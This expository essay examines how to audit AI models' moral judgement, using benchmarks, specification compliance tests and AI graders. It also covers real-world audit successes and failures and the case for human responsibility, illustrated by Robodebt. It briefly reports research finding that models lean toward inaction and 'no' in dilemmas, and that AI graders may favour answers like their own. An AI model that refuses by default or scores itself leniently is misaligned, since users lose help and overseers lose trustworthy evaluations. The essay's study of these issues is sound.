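An answer alone also reveals little about the judgement behind it. A model might tell the woman not to open the letters because her father has a right to privacy, or because it tends to say no. Dolan (2025), in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, reports on a study in which language models favoured inaction in moral dilemmas and answered "no" more often than "yes", even when the situations were logically identical.

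An auditor can check whether a model's moral judgements are consistent by rewording the question. If a model answers no to both "May I open his letters?" and "Should I leave his letters unopened?", it contradicts itself, and the auditor can report that without knowing the right answer. Irrelevant details can also change a model's judgements. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (Zhu and Lazar, 2026) cites a study in which emotional but morally irrelevant context shifted models' judgements by more than 30%, even in fairly clear cases. But a model can be consistent and still give bad advice, for example by always telling carers to do whatever their relative wants.

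### Scoring the reasoning

*MoReBench* (2025), by Chiu, Lee and colleagues, scores a model's reasoning rather than its conclusions. The researchers recruited 53 people with training or professional experience in moral philosophy, who wrote 23,018 scoring criteria for 1,000 scenarios. Some scenarios involve a person who wants advice, while others require an AI system to act by itself. In one of these, a research agent could get scarce medicine to sick children by bending reporting rules.

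Each scenario has at least 20 criteria, weighted from −3 for something very harmful to +3 for something essential. For the woman's question, an expert might give +3 for considering her father's privacy, +2 for suggesting that she talk to him first, and −3 for advising her to impersonate him. An AI model then judges whether each response meets each criterion.

The researchers applied this method to the "thinking traces" of 14 models, the working notes a model produces before answering. On average, the traces satisfied 81.1% of the criteria about avoiding harmful or illegal advice, but only 47.9% of those about weighing considerations against each other. A model's performance was almost unrelated to its scores in maths or coding.

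To check that the criteria did not favour one conclusion, experts wrote good arguments for opposite conclusions in 30 of the scenarios. The two sets of arguments averaged 0.53 and 0.55, where 1 is a perfect score, and the difference was not statistically significant. An auditor can therefore assess the reasoning without first deciding which conclusion is right. But two models could also both score well while giving opposite answers about whether the woman should open the letters.

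Zhu and Lazar think the benchmark underestimates AI models. For 100 of the scenarios, they asked three leading models to write criteria for a good answer, as the experts had done. The models' lists covered 83.6% to 89.0% of the experts' criteria, although the same models' ordinary answers scored only about 70%. Zhu and Lazar also found that 44% of the experts' criteria were more specific than the benchmark's instructions allowed. When they had an AI model rewrite these criteria in more general terms, the average score of 13 models rose from 70.9 to 89.3.

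The lists are good evidence that models know which considerations are relevant, but weaker evidence that they can weigh them, because a long list can include nearly everything without showing what matters most. The higher scores are also hard to interpret, since general criteria are easier to meet and AI models did both the rewriting and the grading. After the change, the small model Gemma 3 4B scored 89.0 and the much more powerful Claude Opus 4.6 scored 90.2. Either small models reason about these dilemmas nearly as well as large ones, or the revised test is too easy to tell them apart.

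### Acceptable answers and the right reasons

In 2026, researchers from Google DeepMind and several universities published a proposal in *Nature* for testing the moral competence of AI models. According to UAB Reporter (2026), the news service of co-author and philosopher Joshua May's university, their main distinction is between moral *performance*, which means producing morally appropriate answers, and moral *competence*, which means basing those answers on morally relevant considerations.

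The charity's chatbot might advise the woman to talk to her father first because his consent matters, or because advice columns often say such things. Her question alone would not show the difference. But if another carer's father is violent, a chatbot that only repeats common advice could put her in danger. The researchers therefore regard competence as the best evidence that a model will perform reliably across many situations. (Whether a competent model would also be answerable for its advice is a separate question.)

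A model's explanation may not describe how it reached its answer, so asking for its reasons does not solve the problem. Auditors may also be unable to read the reasoning a model writes out before answering. For many commercial models, *MoReBench* had access only to a summary of that reasoning.

The proposal is to change the facts of a case and see whether the model's answer changes too. For example, lying to a spouse is usually wrong, but not if the lie protects a surprise party, and the day of the week makes no difference. An auditor could test the charity's chatbot in the same way.

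| Change to the woman's question | Should the advice change? |
|---|---|
| Her father has asked her to deal with his post | Yes, because he has given permission |
| She suspects her brother, who lives with their father | Yes, because an open conversation might warn him |
| She asks on a Tuesday instead of a Monday | No |
| The auditor asks for a choice between A and B instead of a written reply | No |

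If the advice changes only when it should, the auditor has evidence of what the advice depends on without having to trust the model's explanation. The last row is a serious test because the DeepMind proposal describes research in which models gave different, sometimes opposite, answers to the same question depending on whether they had to choose from a list or reply briefly in their own words.

People seeking advice also leave out relevant details. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, criticise existing tests for using scenarios that already highlight the moral features, and for rarely checking whether a model recognises when it needs more information. The woman might not mention that her father has dementia, so a good adviser would ask about his health before answering.

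A model may still do well because its training data included the test questions. Language models have learned from published dilemmas and the commentary on them, and they are good at predicting what a questioner wants to hear. The DeepMind proposal therefore calls for new questions designed to make such predictions fail, and *MoReBench* keeps half of its scenarios private. Neither measure ensures that a model will behave the same way outside a test. With users' consent, an application auditor could compare the test results with a sample of real conversations.

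May does not believe current models are morally competent, but thinks future ones might be. Cosmos Institute's *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* is more optimistic, and says AI systems are probably better at moral reasoning than the median human. It invites sceptics to try their own dilemmas on the best models. Doing so is a reasonable way to judge performance, but a few impressive conversations cannot show whether the model would respond properly if the facts were different.

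### Testing a model against its developer's rules

Some developers publish a document describing how their models should behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution. Auditors can use these documents as a baseline that the developer has already accepted.

Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, describe OpenAI's test of how well its models comply with its Model Spec, which uses 596 prompts to cover 225 points in the document. Compliance was 72% for GPT-4o, 89% for GPT-5 Thinking and 87% for the later GPT-5.4 Thinking. In one prompt, a developer tells the model to reply only with a single haiku, and a user asks for three. The model passes if it writes one. This tests whether the model puts the developer's instructions above the user's, which has little to do with moral judgement. Guo and Wolfe warn against taking the overall scores too seriously, because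 the test does not weight the prompts by importance and uses simple, everyday situations.

In *SpecEval*, Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues (2025) used 2,360 prompts to run an outside audit of 16 models. They argued that a model should at least follow its developer's rules when judged by another copy of itself. By this measure, Anthropic's models complied 81.6% of the time, OpenAI's 75.9% and Google's 64%.

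One of their findings shows that a model can break a rule by doing the right thing, so this audit, like others, was only as reliable as its baseline. Under OpenAI's specification, models were supposed to prevent imminent harm, but also to give only generic advice and admit their lack of expertise. When users described an emergency, several models explained how to perform CPR, and the AI judges marked them as non-compliant. Ahmed and colleagues concluded that the rule was badly worded, since CPR would have helped to prevent the harm.

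Rules can also conflict. In *Stress-testing model specs reveals character differences among language models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) generated more than 300,000 questions that force a model to choose between two values, and put them to 12 models. Asked whether an internet company should charge poorer communities less, Claude Opus 4 argued for equal access, while GPT-4.1 emphasised profit. In more than 70,000 cases, some models favoured a value that others opposed. Where models disagreed most, all five OpenAI models tested were 5 to 13 times more likely to violate OpenAI's specification. Often no answer could easily satisfy the specification, for example because it required models both to assume good intentions and to refuse dangerous requests. In such cases the auditor has found a fault in the rules and cannot fairly blame the model alone.

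A developer can avoid some of these conflicts by leaving more to the model's judgement, but the auditor then has less to check. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Behavior Specification Transparency* (2025) criticised Anthropic's then-current constitution because it let the model decide how to balance its principles, and so did not fully specify what the model should do when they conflicted. Meaning Alignment Institute's *Model Integrity and Character* defends Anthropic's approach, which its newer constitution continues, on the grounds that AI systems will face situations that no rulebook anticipated. If this is right, compliance tests will reveal least about the situations where judgement matters most, and auditors will also need to test competence.

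### When AI models do the grading

These audits involve thousands of responses, so researchers usually have AI models grade them. A grader may share the faults of the model it assesses. If a developer has trained all its models to give too little weight to an elderly person's privacy, one of them could grade the chatbot's advice to the woman and fail to flag the problem. In OpenAI's test, GPT-5 Thinking was the grader and also received the highest score. It may have deserved that score, but the test does not rule out that it gave higher scores to answers like its own.

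Using graders from several developers helps. Ahmed and colleagues found that their results changed little when they averaged the verdicts of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. However, when Zhang and colleagues had three models from the same companies judge compliance with OpenAI's specification, they found only moderate agreement (0.42 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). The graders often interpreted the same rule differently. Even if they had agreed, they could still be wrong, because models from different companies learn from much of the same text.

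Auditors can also compare the AI grader with human experts to see whether it applies the criteria as they would. In *MoReBench*, two experts graded responses in 100 scenarios. They largely agreed with each other, and the AI grader matched them fairly well.

### Comparing a model with an ethicist

Another approach is to have people rate a model's moral advice alongside a human expert's. Danica Dillion and colleagues compared GPT-4o with the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who writes the *New York Times* advice column "The Ethicist". According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, 900 people rated advice on 50 dilemmas without knowing that some of it came from an AI. They found GPT-4o's advice more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's, and about as nuanced.

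*Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* (Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch, 2026) used the same column, but its 187 participants included 17 academics and clergy with expertise in ethics. The researchers gave GPT-4 one of Appiah's replies as a model of style and chose dilemmas published after GPT-4's release. Participants found GPT-4's advice and Appiah's about equally useful, and when they had to choose, they picked GPT-4's 57% of the time. The experts picked it 55.5% of the time, but there were too few of them to tell whether this was a real preference.

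These studies show that people value the models' advice, which matters to a charity that wants carers to use its chatbot, but they don't show that the advice is correct. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus says in Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Seem as Ethical as a New York Times Advice Columnist* that people who read a dilemma quickly might have trouble accepting an answer that Appiah had thought about for a long time. Raters may also respond to the writing. GPT-4o used more moral and positive language than Appiah, and *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* (2025) argues that style explains the high ratings in an earlier study that compared a model with undergraduates. Style is probably not the whole explanation, because the AI still did well when Meincke and colleagues made the styles similar.

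People's judgements of advice also depend on who they believe wrote it, which does not affect its quality. In a second experiment by Meincke and colleagues, 53.2% preferred the human's advice when they knew who had written it, compared with 46.3% when they did not. *A moral Turing test* likewise found that people agreed more with moral justifications they believed a human had written, whoever had actually written them.

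### Who writes the answer key?

An auditor of moral judgement has no set of correct answers that everyone accepts. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* discusses MedEthEx, an early program that learned from a medical ethicist's verdicts on cases such as a patient refusing treatment. The program could not learn from two ethicists who disagreed, so at best it could predict what its trainer would say. *MoReBench* represents more opinions because it used 53 experts, but 83% of them came from the United States, the United Kingdom or Canada. Norms also differ between families, so a daughter who opens her father's post may be doing her duty or insulting him, depending on the family. The DeepMind proposal acknowledges that a clever test cannot solve this problem and suggests an international effort to develop tests for different cultures.

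People disagree much less about some cases. Every model that Zhang and colleagues tested was more likely to refuse requests involving a risk of child grooming, even though the models differed widely on other questions. An auditor could safely fault a model that helped with such requests. People who disagree about the verdict can also often agree on which facts are relevant. Someone who would open the letters and someone who would not can both accept that the father's permission matters and that the day of the week does not.

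The charity's auditor could therefore report that the chatbot never asks about permission, and both of them would want it fixed. If the chatbot does ask, learns that the father has refused, and still tells the woman to open the letters because his savings are at risk, they will disagree about whether the auditor has found a fault.

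## When do audits change what organisations do?

In *The Audit Society*, the accounting professor Michael Power argued that audits often reassure people without telling them much about what an organisation does. Auditing had grown rapidly in Britain and North America since the early 1980s, spreading from company accounts to medicine, teaching and the environment. Power attributed this growth to political demands for accountability. According to LSE, where he taught, he found that direct government had given way to supervision through regulators and organisations' own internal controls. Organisations then adopted numerical measures of performance to make themselves "auditable".

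An auditor can't watch everything an organisation does, so she usually checks the organisation's own controls. A bank might require its staff to read 100 of its chatbot's conversations each week and sign a form confirming that the advice was sound. The auditor asks for ten of the year's 52 forms and finds a signature on every one. She can truthfully report that staff completed the forms, even if they only skimmed the conversations and missed some terrible advice about debt. If two signatures had been missing, the bank might have bought software that reminds staff to sign, which would improve the next audit's result without changing the advice customers get.

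Checking controls still makes sense, because nobody could reread a million conversations. But the auditor could read 50 of them herself and compare her view of the advice with what the staff had signed. She would then have some evidence that did not come from the bank's own paperwork.

### Audit washing

In *AI Audit Washing and Accountability*, Goodman and Trehu (2022) warn that AI auditing could turn into "audit washing" unless the rules become more specific and auditors more independent. They think it is still "fanciful" to expect audits of algorithms to work like established financial audits. The word "audit" is part of the problem, because a company can commission a short review of its documents, and customers who hear that it passed an audit may imagine something much more thorough.

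Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024), in *AI auditing*, use the case of HireVue, a hiring software company, to show how much a client can limit an audit's effect. HireVue set the scope of an audit it commissioned from the consultancy ORCAA. It later announced changes, including an end to facial analysis, but only after a privacy group had complained to the US Federal Trade Commission. Critics also accused HireVue of misrepresenting ORCAA's findings.

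Birhane and colleagues wanted to know which audits lead to accountability. They collected 341 academic audit studies from 2018 to 2022, mostly conference papers, and reviewed examples of audit work by journalists, civil society groups, governments, law firms, consultancies and companies. They looked for documented effects such as fines, new policies, changes to a system or even news coverage.

Only some of the audits led to accountability. Journalists had the most impact. Investigations by ProPublica and The Markup contributed to the abolition of a liver transplant algorithm that favoured rich, urban patients, and to a settlement that required Facebook to stop using one of its tools for targeting housing advertisements. Civil society groups often succeeded through the courts. In Idaho, the American Civil Liberties Union won an injunction against an algorithm's cuts to support for people with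 developmental disabilities.

The effects of academic audits were often unclear. Among studies of products, models and algorithms, 32.5% of abstracts mentioned bias, but only 14% mentioned accountability.

The comparison probably favours journalists. The researchers chose two of the news outlets most prominent for this work, but their academic sample included obscure papers as well as famous ones. Academic papers can also take years to have an effect. The researchers' explanation is still plausible. The auditors who changed something usually named a particular company or agency, made specific demands, and worked with the people harmed or with someone who could act. These choices seemed to matter more than the details of the testing or whether the audit came before or after release.

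### Independence, access, publicity and consequences

Independence prevents an auditor from softening or narrowing the findings to please the client. Birhane and colleagues count any auditor under contract to the audited organisation as "internal", including the firms that platforms hire for their audits under the EU's Digital Services Act. Diakopoulos is less strict, and thinks an audit by a company's own staff can have value if their unit has enough power and independence. But companies can ignore independent auditors or attack their methods, and often refuse to give them information.

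An auditor can miss faults in parts of a system she can't access. Diakopoulos regards being able to query a model and observe its outputs as the minimum level of access. Access to a chatbot model's weights, the numbers set during training, would help her check whether someone could remove the chatbot's safeguards by training it further. She may also need access to more than one company, because the business that runs a chatbot has often built it on another developer's model.

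Making an audit public makes it harder for the organisation to hide an unwelcome result and lets other people check the auditor's work, but it also exposes the auditor to criticism. Diakopoulos argues that a company finds it harder to dispute what an audit means if it cannot fault the method, so auditors should be clear about the questions they did not ask, the thresholds they used and the limits of their data.

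Finally, someone has to be able to impose consequences, or the organisation can accept every finding and change nothing. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, fined TikTok £12.7 million for misusing children's data. The US standards agency NIST has influenced policy with its AI guidance but cannot enforce it. In New York, a law requiring bias audits had little effect while the city rarely checked them. Even a regulator that can issue large fines can have the problem Power described, because Birhane and colleagues observe that regulators' audits also tend to examine procedures more than substance.

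### A success: the Gender Shades audit

For the 2018 study *Gender Shades*, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial software that guesses a person's gender from a photograph. The products came from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii, which makes Face++. The test photographs showed parliamentarians and had a more even mix of genders and skin tones than the usual test sets. The products' overall accuracy ranged from 87.9% to 93.7%, but Biometric Update reports that IBM's software correctly classified only 65.3% of darker-skinned women.

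The researchers sent their results to the three companies in December 2017 and published them, naming the companies, in February 2018. In August 2018, Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test for *Actionable Auditing* and added products from Amazon and Kairos.

| Company | Error rate for darker-skinned women, May 2017 | Error rate for darker-skinned women, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |
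| Megvii (Face++) | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Amazon | Not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | Not tested | 22.5% |

All three original companies released new versions within about seven months. IBM and Microsoft mentioned *Gender Shades* when they announced theirs, which is good evidence that the audit influenced them. The comparison with Amazon and Kairos is weaker evidence, because nobody had measured those two companies' error rates in 2017, so they may have improved too.

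The auditors had no contract with the companies and needed no more access than an ordinary customer has. No regulator forced the companies to act, but the publicity was embarrassing, and each company could see that its rivals might fix the problem first. The method was still open to dispute. IBM reported an error rate of just 3.46% for darker-skinned women on its own version of the test, because it counted only the results to which its software assigned a confidence above 99%.

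The improvement was also narrow. *Saving Face* (2020) found that the gaps between groups in Amazon's and Microsoft's systems were smallest in gender classification, the task researchers had publicly audited, and suggested that companies may fix only what outsiders test. Classifying gender is also a different task from identifying a person. When NIST tested 189 algorithms that check whether two photographs show the same person, it found that false matches could be 10 to 100 times as common for Asian and African American faces as for white ones, depending on the algorithm.

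Efforts to improve accuracy could also create ethical problems. IBM assembled a more diverse set of faces from Flickr photographs, but the people in them had not agreed to appear in a facial recognition dataset. An auditor who only repeated the accuracy test would have counted any resulting improvement as progress and missed the lack of consent.

Lower error rates also could not settle whether police should use facial recognition. Campaigners and politicians had cited *Gender Shades* in their letters, but IBM, Amazon and Microsoft acted only in June 2020, after widespread protests for racial equality and more than two years after the audit. IBM left the facial recognition market, and Amazon and Microsoft suspended sales to the police.

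### A failure: the Ali Enterprises factory

On 11 September 2012, a fire at the Ali Enterprises clothing factory in Baldia Town, Karachi, killed 264 people, a count revised from 259 after DNA and forensic analysis, according to The Express Tribune (2020). Three weeks earlier, on 20 August, the Italian company RINA had certified the factory under SA8000, a voluntary standard for working conditions. SAI, the organisation behind the standard, confirms the date in its *Q & A*.

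Many of the workers could not get out. According to Dawn, a lawyer for two men accused of starting the fire told Pakistan's Supreme Court that three of the factory's gates were locked and that iron grilles covered the windows. He had a reason to blame the building's owners, but survivors also described jumping from a high window to escape.

RINA (2018) maintains that the factory met the standard when RINA audited it in two stages, about two months before the fire. It says photographs taken afterwards suggest conditions had changed substantially. A former worker quoted in Clean Clothes Campaign's *Accountability for the Ali Enterprises Factory Fire* gave another explanation: "Fire extinguishers were only installed on the days that auditors would visit." If so, an auditor could have recorded exactly what she saw and still certified a dangerous factory.

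In a complaint described by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, campaigners made the more serious allegation that neither RINA nor its Pakistani subcontractor had ever visited the factory. This is hard to reconcile with RINA's account. The audit report might help settle the matter, but RINA says it cannot release the report for legal reasons.

The complaint went to the Italy National Contact Point (2020), a government body that handles complaints against multinational companies. The body recommended that RINA make a humanitarian gesture, without implying liability, and take more care in high-risk countries and industries. RINA did not agree to let the conciliator's report be published, so it also stayed confidential.

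It is still unclear how the fire started. A court sentenced two men to death for arson in 2020, but the Supreme Court overturned their convictions in June 2026. That October, it refused the provincial government's request to reconsider (Abbasi, 2026, *SC dismisses Sindh govt's review pleas in Baldia factory fire case*). For a safety audit, the cause matters less than whether people could escape. The research agency Forensic Architecture simulated the fire and concluded that hundreds of lives could have been saved if someone had identified the factory's lax safety and acted on it.

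### What the factory has in common with an AI ethics audit

SA8000 is similar to the baseline of an ethics-based audit. It is voluntary, it concerns how people ought to be treated and, according to RINA, it encourages organisations to develop a management system. Zaheer (2012), in *Italy-based firm under fire for Karachi factory disaster*, reports that a factory obtained the certificate after an audit of its policies, procedures and documentation. AstraZeneca's ethics auditors also relied on documents and interviews. Just as a factory manager can borrow fire extinguishers for the day of an audit, a business that chooses which projects are closely examined can leave out a troublesome one.

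Everyone involved with the factory would have accepted that workers must be able to escape a fire, so its certificate did not fail because of a disagreement about ethics. Similarly, even if an organisation chooses excellent principles for its AI, an audit can mislead people when the evidence comes mainly from the organisation itself. Problems with AI may also take longer to notice. The fire exposed the factory's conditions in a day, but software that wrongly ranks some hospital patients as less urgent might run for years before anyone compares its rankings with what happened to the patients.

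A single disaster, studied because so many people died, can't show how often social audits fail. It did lead to some reform. RINA says that the body overseeing SA8000 certification significantly revised the standard afterwards, especially on fire safety.

### How current AI audits compare

*A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* compares AI audits with those in aerospace, where auditors are independent, follow a traceable process set by a standard, and test the whole system if a fault could arise at that level. The researchers screened 4,259 documents and found 58 about auditing how an AI system interacts with its surroundings. Their search ended in November 2024, so it missed later work.

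Developers of the audited system took part in 46.6% of these audits. Their involvement can be useful. In one example from radiology, a radiologist and a data scientist had to spend hours together reading every case in which the AI had failed, and an outsider might not have understood the failures. But developers who help judge their own system may overlook the same problems in the audit that they overlooked during development.

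Some auditors also claimed to have tested more than they had. One group said it was auditing *systems* for detecting melanoma, but measured only how well the *models* classified images. That measurement would not show whether a doctor ignored a correct warning or trusted a wrong one.

Only four of the 58 documents assessed oversight, meaning whether anyone had clear authority over decisions such as stopping a system or ordering a repair. If no one has that authority, an auditor who finds a serious fault may have nobody to report it to.

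### Are weak audits better than none?

Mona Sloane warned that toothless audits can legitimise harmful systems. Manheim, Martin and colleagues similarly argue in *The necessity of AI audit standards boards* (2025) that current approaches "can be actively harmful". They think internal auditing easily becomes "safety-washing", and that industry-led audits and standards lack credibility and undermine other efforts. *Can AI be Accountable?* (2025) repeats a warning from Birhane and colleagues that audits can reinforce existing power inequalities.

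A weak audit does the most damage when it replaces a better check. A clothing retailer that would have sent its own inspector to Karachi might accept a certificate instead. A hospital might skip its own trial of a diagnostic tool because the vendor has a favourable audit report. In both cases, people would have been safer with no audit, as long as everyone knew there hadn't been one.

A counterargument is that strict enforcement needs records and skills that take time to build. New York's bias audits were often poor, but because they were published, researchers and the state's auditors could check them. Some AI ethics auditors have persuaded clients to keep better records, which could help a future regulator. The AI Now Institute describes a fast-developing industry around AI audits, so more people are learning how to do them. However, firms that profit from quick, undemanding audits will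 have a reason to oppose stricter ones.

The value of a weak audit therefore depends largely on whether it leaves evidence that other people can use. New York's did, but the Karachi audit produced a certificate and a report that is still confidential. Clean Clothes Campaign wants companies and auditors to publish all social audit reports, and governments to make auditors liable when they fail to identify risks. Liability would give auditors a strong reason to look harder, although some might respond by refusing to audit the most dangerous factories, where a careful inspection could save the most lives.

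## Why should a human remain responsible?

People give at least four reasons for keeping a human responsible for what an AI system decides, and they often run them together.

| Argument | Claim | If a model judges better than a typical official | What the argument supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Only people understand context and moral reasons | Fails | Human judgement wherever people still do better |
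| Answerability | Someone must explain a harmful decision, apologise, compensate the victim and face a penalty | Survives | A person or organisation that answers for the system |
| Authority | Contested choices about values belong to people with a mandate | Survives | Human control over the rules |
| Respect | People deserve a hearing from another person | Partly survives | Access to a person who can change the outcome |

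None of the three surviving arguments shows that a person must review every decision. Being responsible for a system is different from reviewing each of its decisions, and Australia's Robodebt scheme shows what happens when nobody takes that responsibility.

### How Robodebt calculated debts

Robodebt was an automated scheme that the Australian government launched in 2015 to recover welfare overpayments. People on benefits reported their earnings every fortnight, and the Department of Human Services suspected that many had reported too little. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry, later investigated what went wrong.

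The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) sets out the calculation. The department took a person's annual income from tax records and divided it by the 26 fortnights in a year. It compared this average with the earnings the person had reported for each fortnight on benefits. If the average was higher, the department inferred that the person had under-reported and invited them to prove otherwise. If they did not, it demanded money back.

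Suppose a student earns A$13,000 by working for ten fortnights, then claims benefits for the other 16 and truthfully reports no income. Her earnings average A$500 a fortnight over the year, so the department infers that she hid A$500 in each of the 16. If an income of A$500 reduces the benefit by A$200 (an invented figure), the department demands 16 × A$200 = A$3,200, although she owes nothing. Peter Whiteford, an expert who reported to the Royal Commission, explains in The Conversation that students were especially unlikely to have stable earnings because the tax year and the academic year do not coincide.

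The method was unlawful because the law based a person's benefit on their income in each fortnight, so an average alone could not establish a debt. According to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023), officials could legitimately use an average if other evidence showed that it matched the person's real earnings, such as confirmation from the person that they had a regular wage. In 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which had the expertise in welfare law, warned about relying on averages alone. That year, Human Services found that just over 95% of the debts it calculated by averaging differed from the amounts it calculated manually.

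The government went ahead and wrongfully recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people, according to The New Daily (2023). The mothers of two young men caught up in the scheme told the Royal Commission that their sons had died by suicide. The government closed the scheme in June 2020. It had expected to save A$4.8 billion but made a net loss of about A$565 million.

### Do people judge better than machines?

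Jamal bases much of his case for human responsibility on the limits of what AI systems can do. He writes that there is no reasoning behind an AI system's output, because the system only calculates probabilities.

The fact that language models calculate probabilities is a weak reason for keeping a human responsible. It describes how they produce an answer but doesn't show what the answer can take into account. Human brains work by electrical and chemical signals, but this doesn't mean people cannot reason. The leading models of late 2026 solve research problems in mathematics that require long chains of argument. Researchers still disagree about how good the models' moral judgement is, but they can test it, and the answer may change with the next model.

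Even Jamal's example depends less on human understanding than he suggests. An official who saw only the Somali payment log might have suspected fraud too, and a model given information about the missing phone network might have identified an innocent explanation.

People still catch some mistakes that machines make. The World Economic Forum's *Why the future of AI governance depends on human judgment* cites a study of more than 32,000 medical scans in which radiologists overrode an AI tool in about 2% of cases. They were right nearly nine times in ten, which would be roughly 570 of 640 scans. That is a good reason to keep radiologists working with that tool. But if a later tool were right in most of the disagreements, the same reasoning would favour the tool. Capability alone can therefore justify human responsibility only until machines do better.

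Jamal's stronger argument is that when decisions appear to come from a system, people stop saying "I approved it" and start saying "the system processed it". This would be a problem even if every decision so far had been excellent, because nobody would answer for the next mistake.

### What is the responsibility gap?

In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias argued in four steps that there may be nobody who can fairly be held responsible for what some machines do.

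1. A person is responsible for an outcome only if they had enough control over it, which means knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose differently.
2. The operator of an ordinary machine has this control as long as the machine works as the manual describes. If it has a flaw, responsibility passes to the manufacturer.
3. A machine that keeps learning while in use changes its own behaviour, so neither the operator nor the manufacturer can predict what it will do.
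4. It would therefore be unjust to hold either of them responsible for a particular mistake.

One of Matthias's examples is a lift system in an office tower that learns from its passengers' movements. It leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and she misses a meeting at great cost to her company. The manufacturer could not have predicted this or prevented all such errors, because the system learns by trial and error. Matthias thought society could not realistically give up such machines, so it would have to find a way to deal with the responsibility gap.

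One reply is that an organisation can be liable even if no individual is at fault. Legislators could make the lift company pay for such losses regardless of what its engineers knew. The company could then buy insurance and include the premium in its prices.

Another reply is that people already answer for processes they do not fully control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, give the example of someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin and can't blame the coin for the result, even though they couldn't predict it. Similarly, the lift company could not foresee this delay, but it knew there would be delays and could have warned customers or limited how long anyone might wait. Matthias accepts that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without a proper warning, though he treats this as a separate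 issue.

These replies largely solve the problem of compensation, but they do less to show whom to blame. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven point out that criminal responsibility usually requires knowledge and intention, which some other forms of legal liability do not. It would still be unfair to punish an engineer for a harm that no reasonable precaution would have prevented. But the same is true of accidents that involve no AI. Matthias says that if a technician steering a vehicle on Mars loses it in a sandstorm, society blames nobody and shares the cost.

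Compensation is only part of answerability. After Robodebt, the government agreed to a A$1.2 billion settlement with the victims. But a government pays with taxpayers' money, so the officials who ran a scheme may lose nothing. The Royal Commission concluded that in November 2019, after receiving advice that averaging was unlawful, the government did not intend to admit error or apologise.

A very capable model could have explained a debt more clearly than most officials, but it could not have resigned over the scheme or repaid anyone from its own money. Its operator could retrain it or switch it off, which might prevent another mistake but would not hold anyone to account for the first. A model with better moral judgement would present the same problem, because even an excellent judge is sometimes wrong.

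Robodebt did not have the responsibility gap Matthias described. As the lawyer Raymond Sun notes in IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*, it "was not technically an AI system". It applied a fixed calculation, and the officials who designed it knew what that calculation was.

### What is meaningful human control?

"Meaningful human control" began as a demand in the debate about autonomous weapons. Campaigners wanted people, not computers, to remain in control of decisions to use lethal force, but nobody had a detailed account of what such control required. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven proposed two necessary conditions for it.

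The *tracking* condition is that a system must respond to the relevant facts and to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it, so that its behaviour would change if those facts or reasons did. An image classifier that seemed to distinguish wolves from huskies shows how a system can fail this condition. It was detecting snow in the background, so it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf.

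Robodebt failed in a similar way. Its calculation ignored when people had earned their income, which was the fact that mattered most in law. Two people with the same annual income had the same fortnightly average, even if only one had worked while on benefits.

The *tracing* condition requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system be able to understand both what the system can do, including its possible effects, and that other people may legitimately hold them responsible for those effects. Suppose programmers know a weapon's limits but believe that its use is the commanders' responsibility, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. No one person understands both, so there is a responsibility gap.

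Neither condition requires a person to approve each action. A commander might keep control by choosing where and when to use a weapon. Road planners might do so by giving self-driving cars a separate lane with no cyclists.

Control also does not make a system good. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven acknowledge that a commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack can meet both conditions. Whether a system meets the tracking condition depends on whose reasons count. Robodebt responded to ministers' wish to pursue more debts, but not to Parliament's rule about fortnightly income. An engineer cannot decide which of these the system should have followed.

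### Who may choose the rules, and who must listen?

Suppose a model gives better advice than any minister on how many people a government may wrongly accuse to recover a given sum. That would be a good reason to consult the model, but it would not give it the right to decide. A philosopher who is wiser than the minister has no right to take over her department either. Voters can remove a minister, and people who lose the argument can try to win the next election.

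The authority argument therefore holds however much AI improves, but it applies mainly to making rules. Once Parliament has decided what evidence the government needs before demanding money, the official who applies that rule to the student has no separate mandate to change it. Parliament could let software apply the rule, provided Parliament could withdraw that permission. Where a rule leaves room for judgement, such as an exemption for "hardship", Parliament would also have to decide how much of that judgement to delegate to the software.

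In Robodebt, it was people who exceeded their authority. Social Services had advised that the scheme needed new legislation. The Cabinet proposal did not explicitly mention averaging and said that the way the department assessed income would not change. Parliament never had the chance to consider the new rule. Its approval would have made averaging lawful, but the student would still have received a bill for money she did not owe.

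The respect argument depends on what a hearing is for. A person accused of owing money needs to tell their side, receive a reasoned answer, and reach someone who can change the decision. A good model with the power to change the decision could provide all of this, perhaps more patiently than a tired official. But it could not offer the attention of a human who has to face the person they are accusing. Many people value that, including the British survey participants who preferred a human even when the AI was as fast and accurate. Others may find it less embarrassing to discuss a debt with a machine.

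This is a good reason to let people ask for a human hearing, especially when they face an accusation or a serious loss, but a much weaker reason to have an official approve every routine payment. The person who listens also needs enough power and training. As complaints about Robodebt grew, Human Services brought in short-term and agency workers, and some staff felt unprepared to help callers in distress. The World Economic Forum's article describes a proposed right to human review in Malaysia that would require the reviewer to have the authority and competence to overrule the machine.

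### The case for letting machines decide

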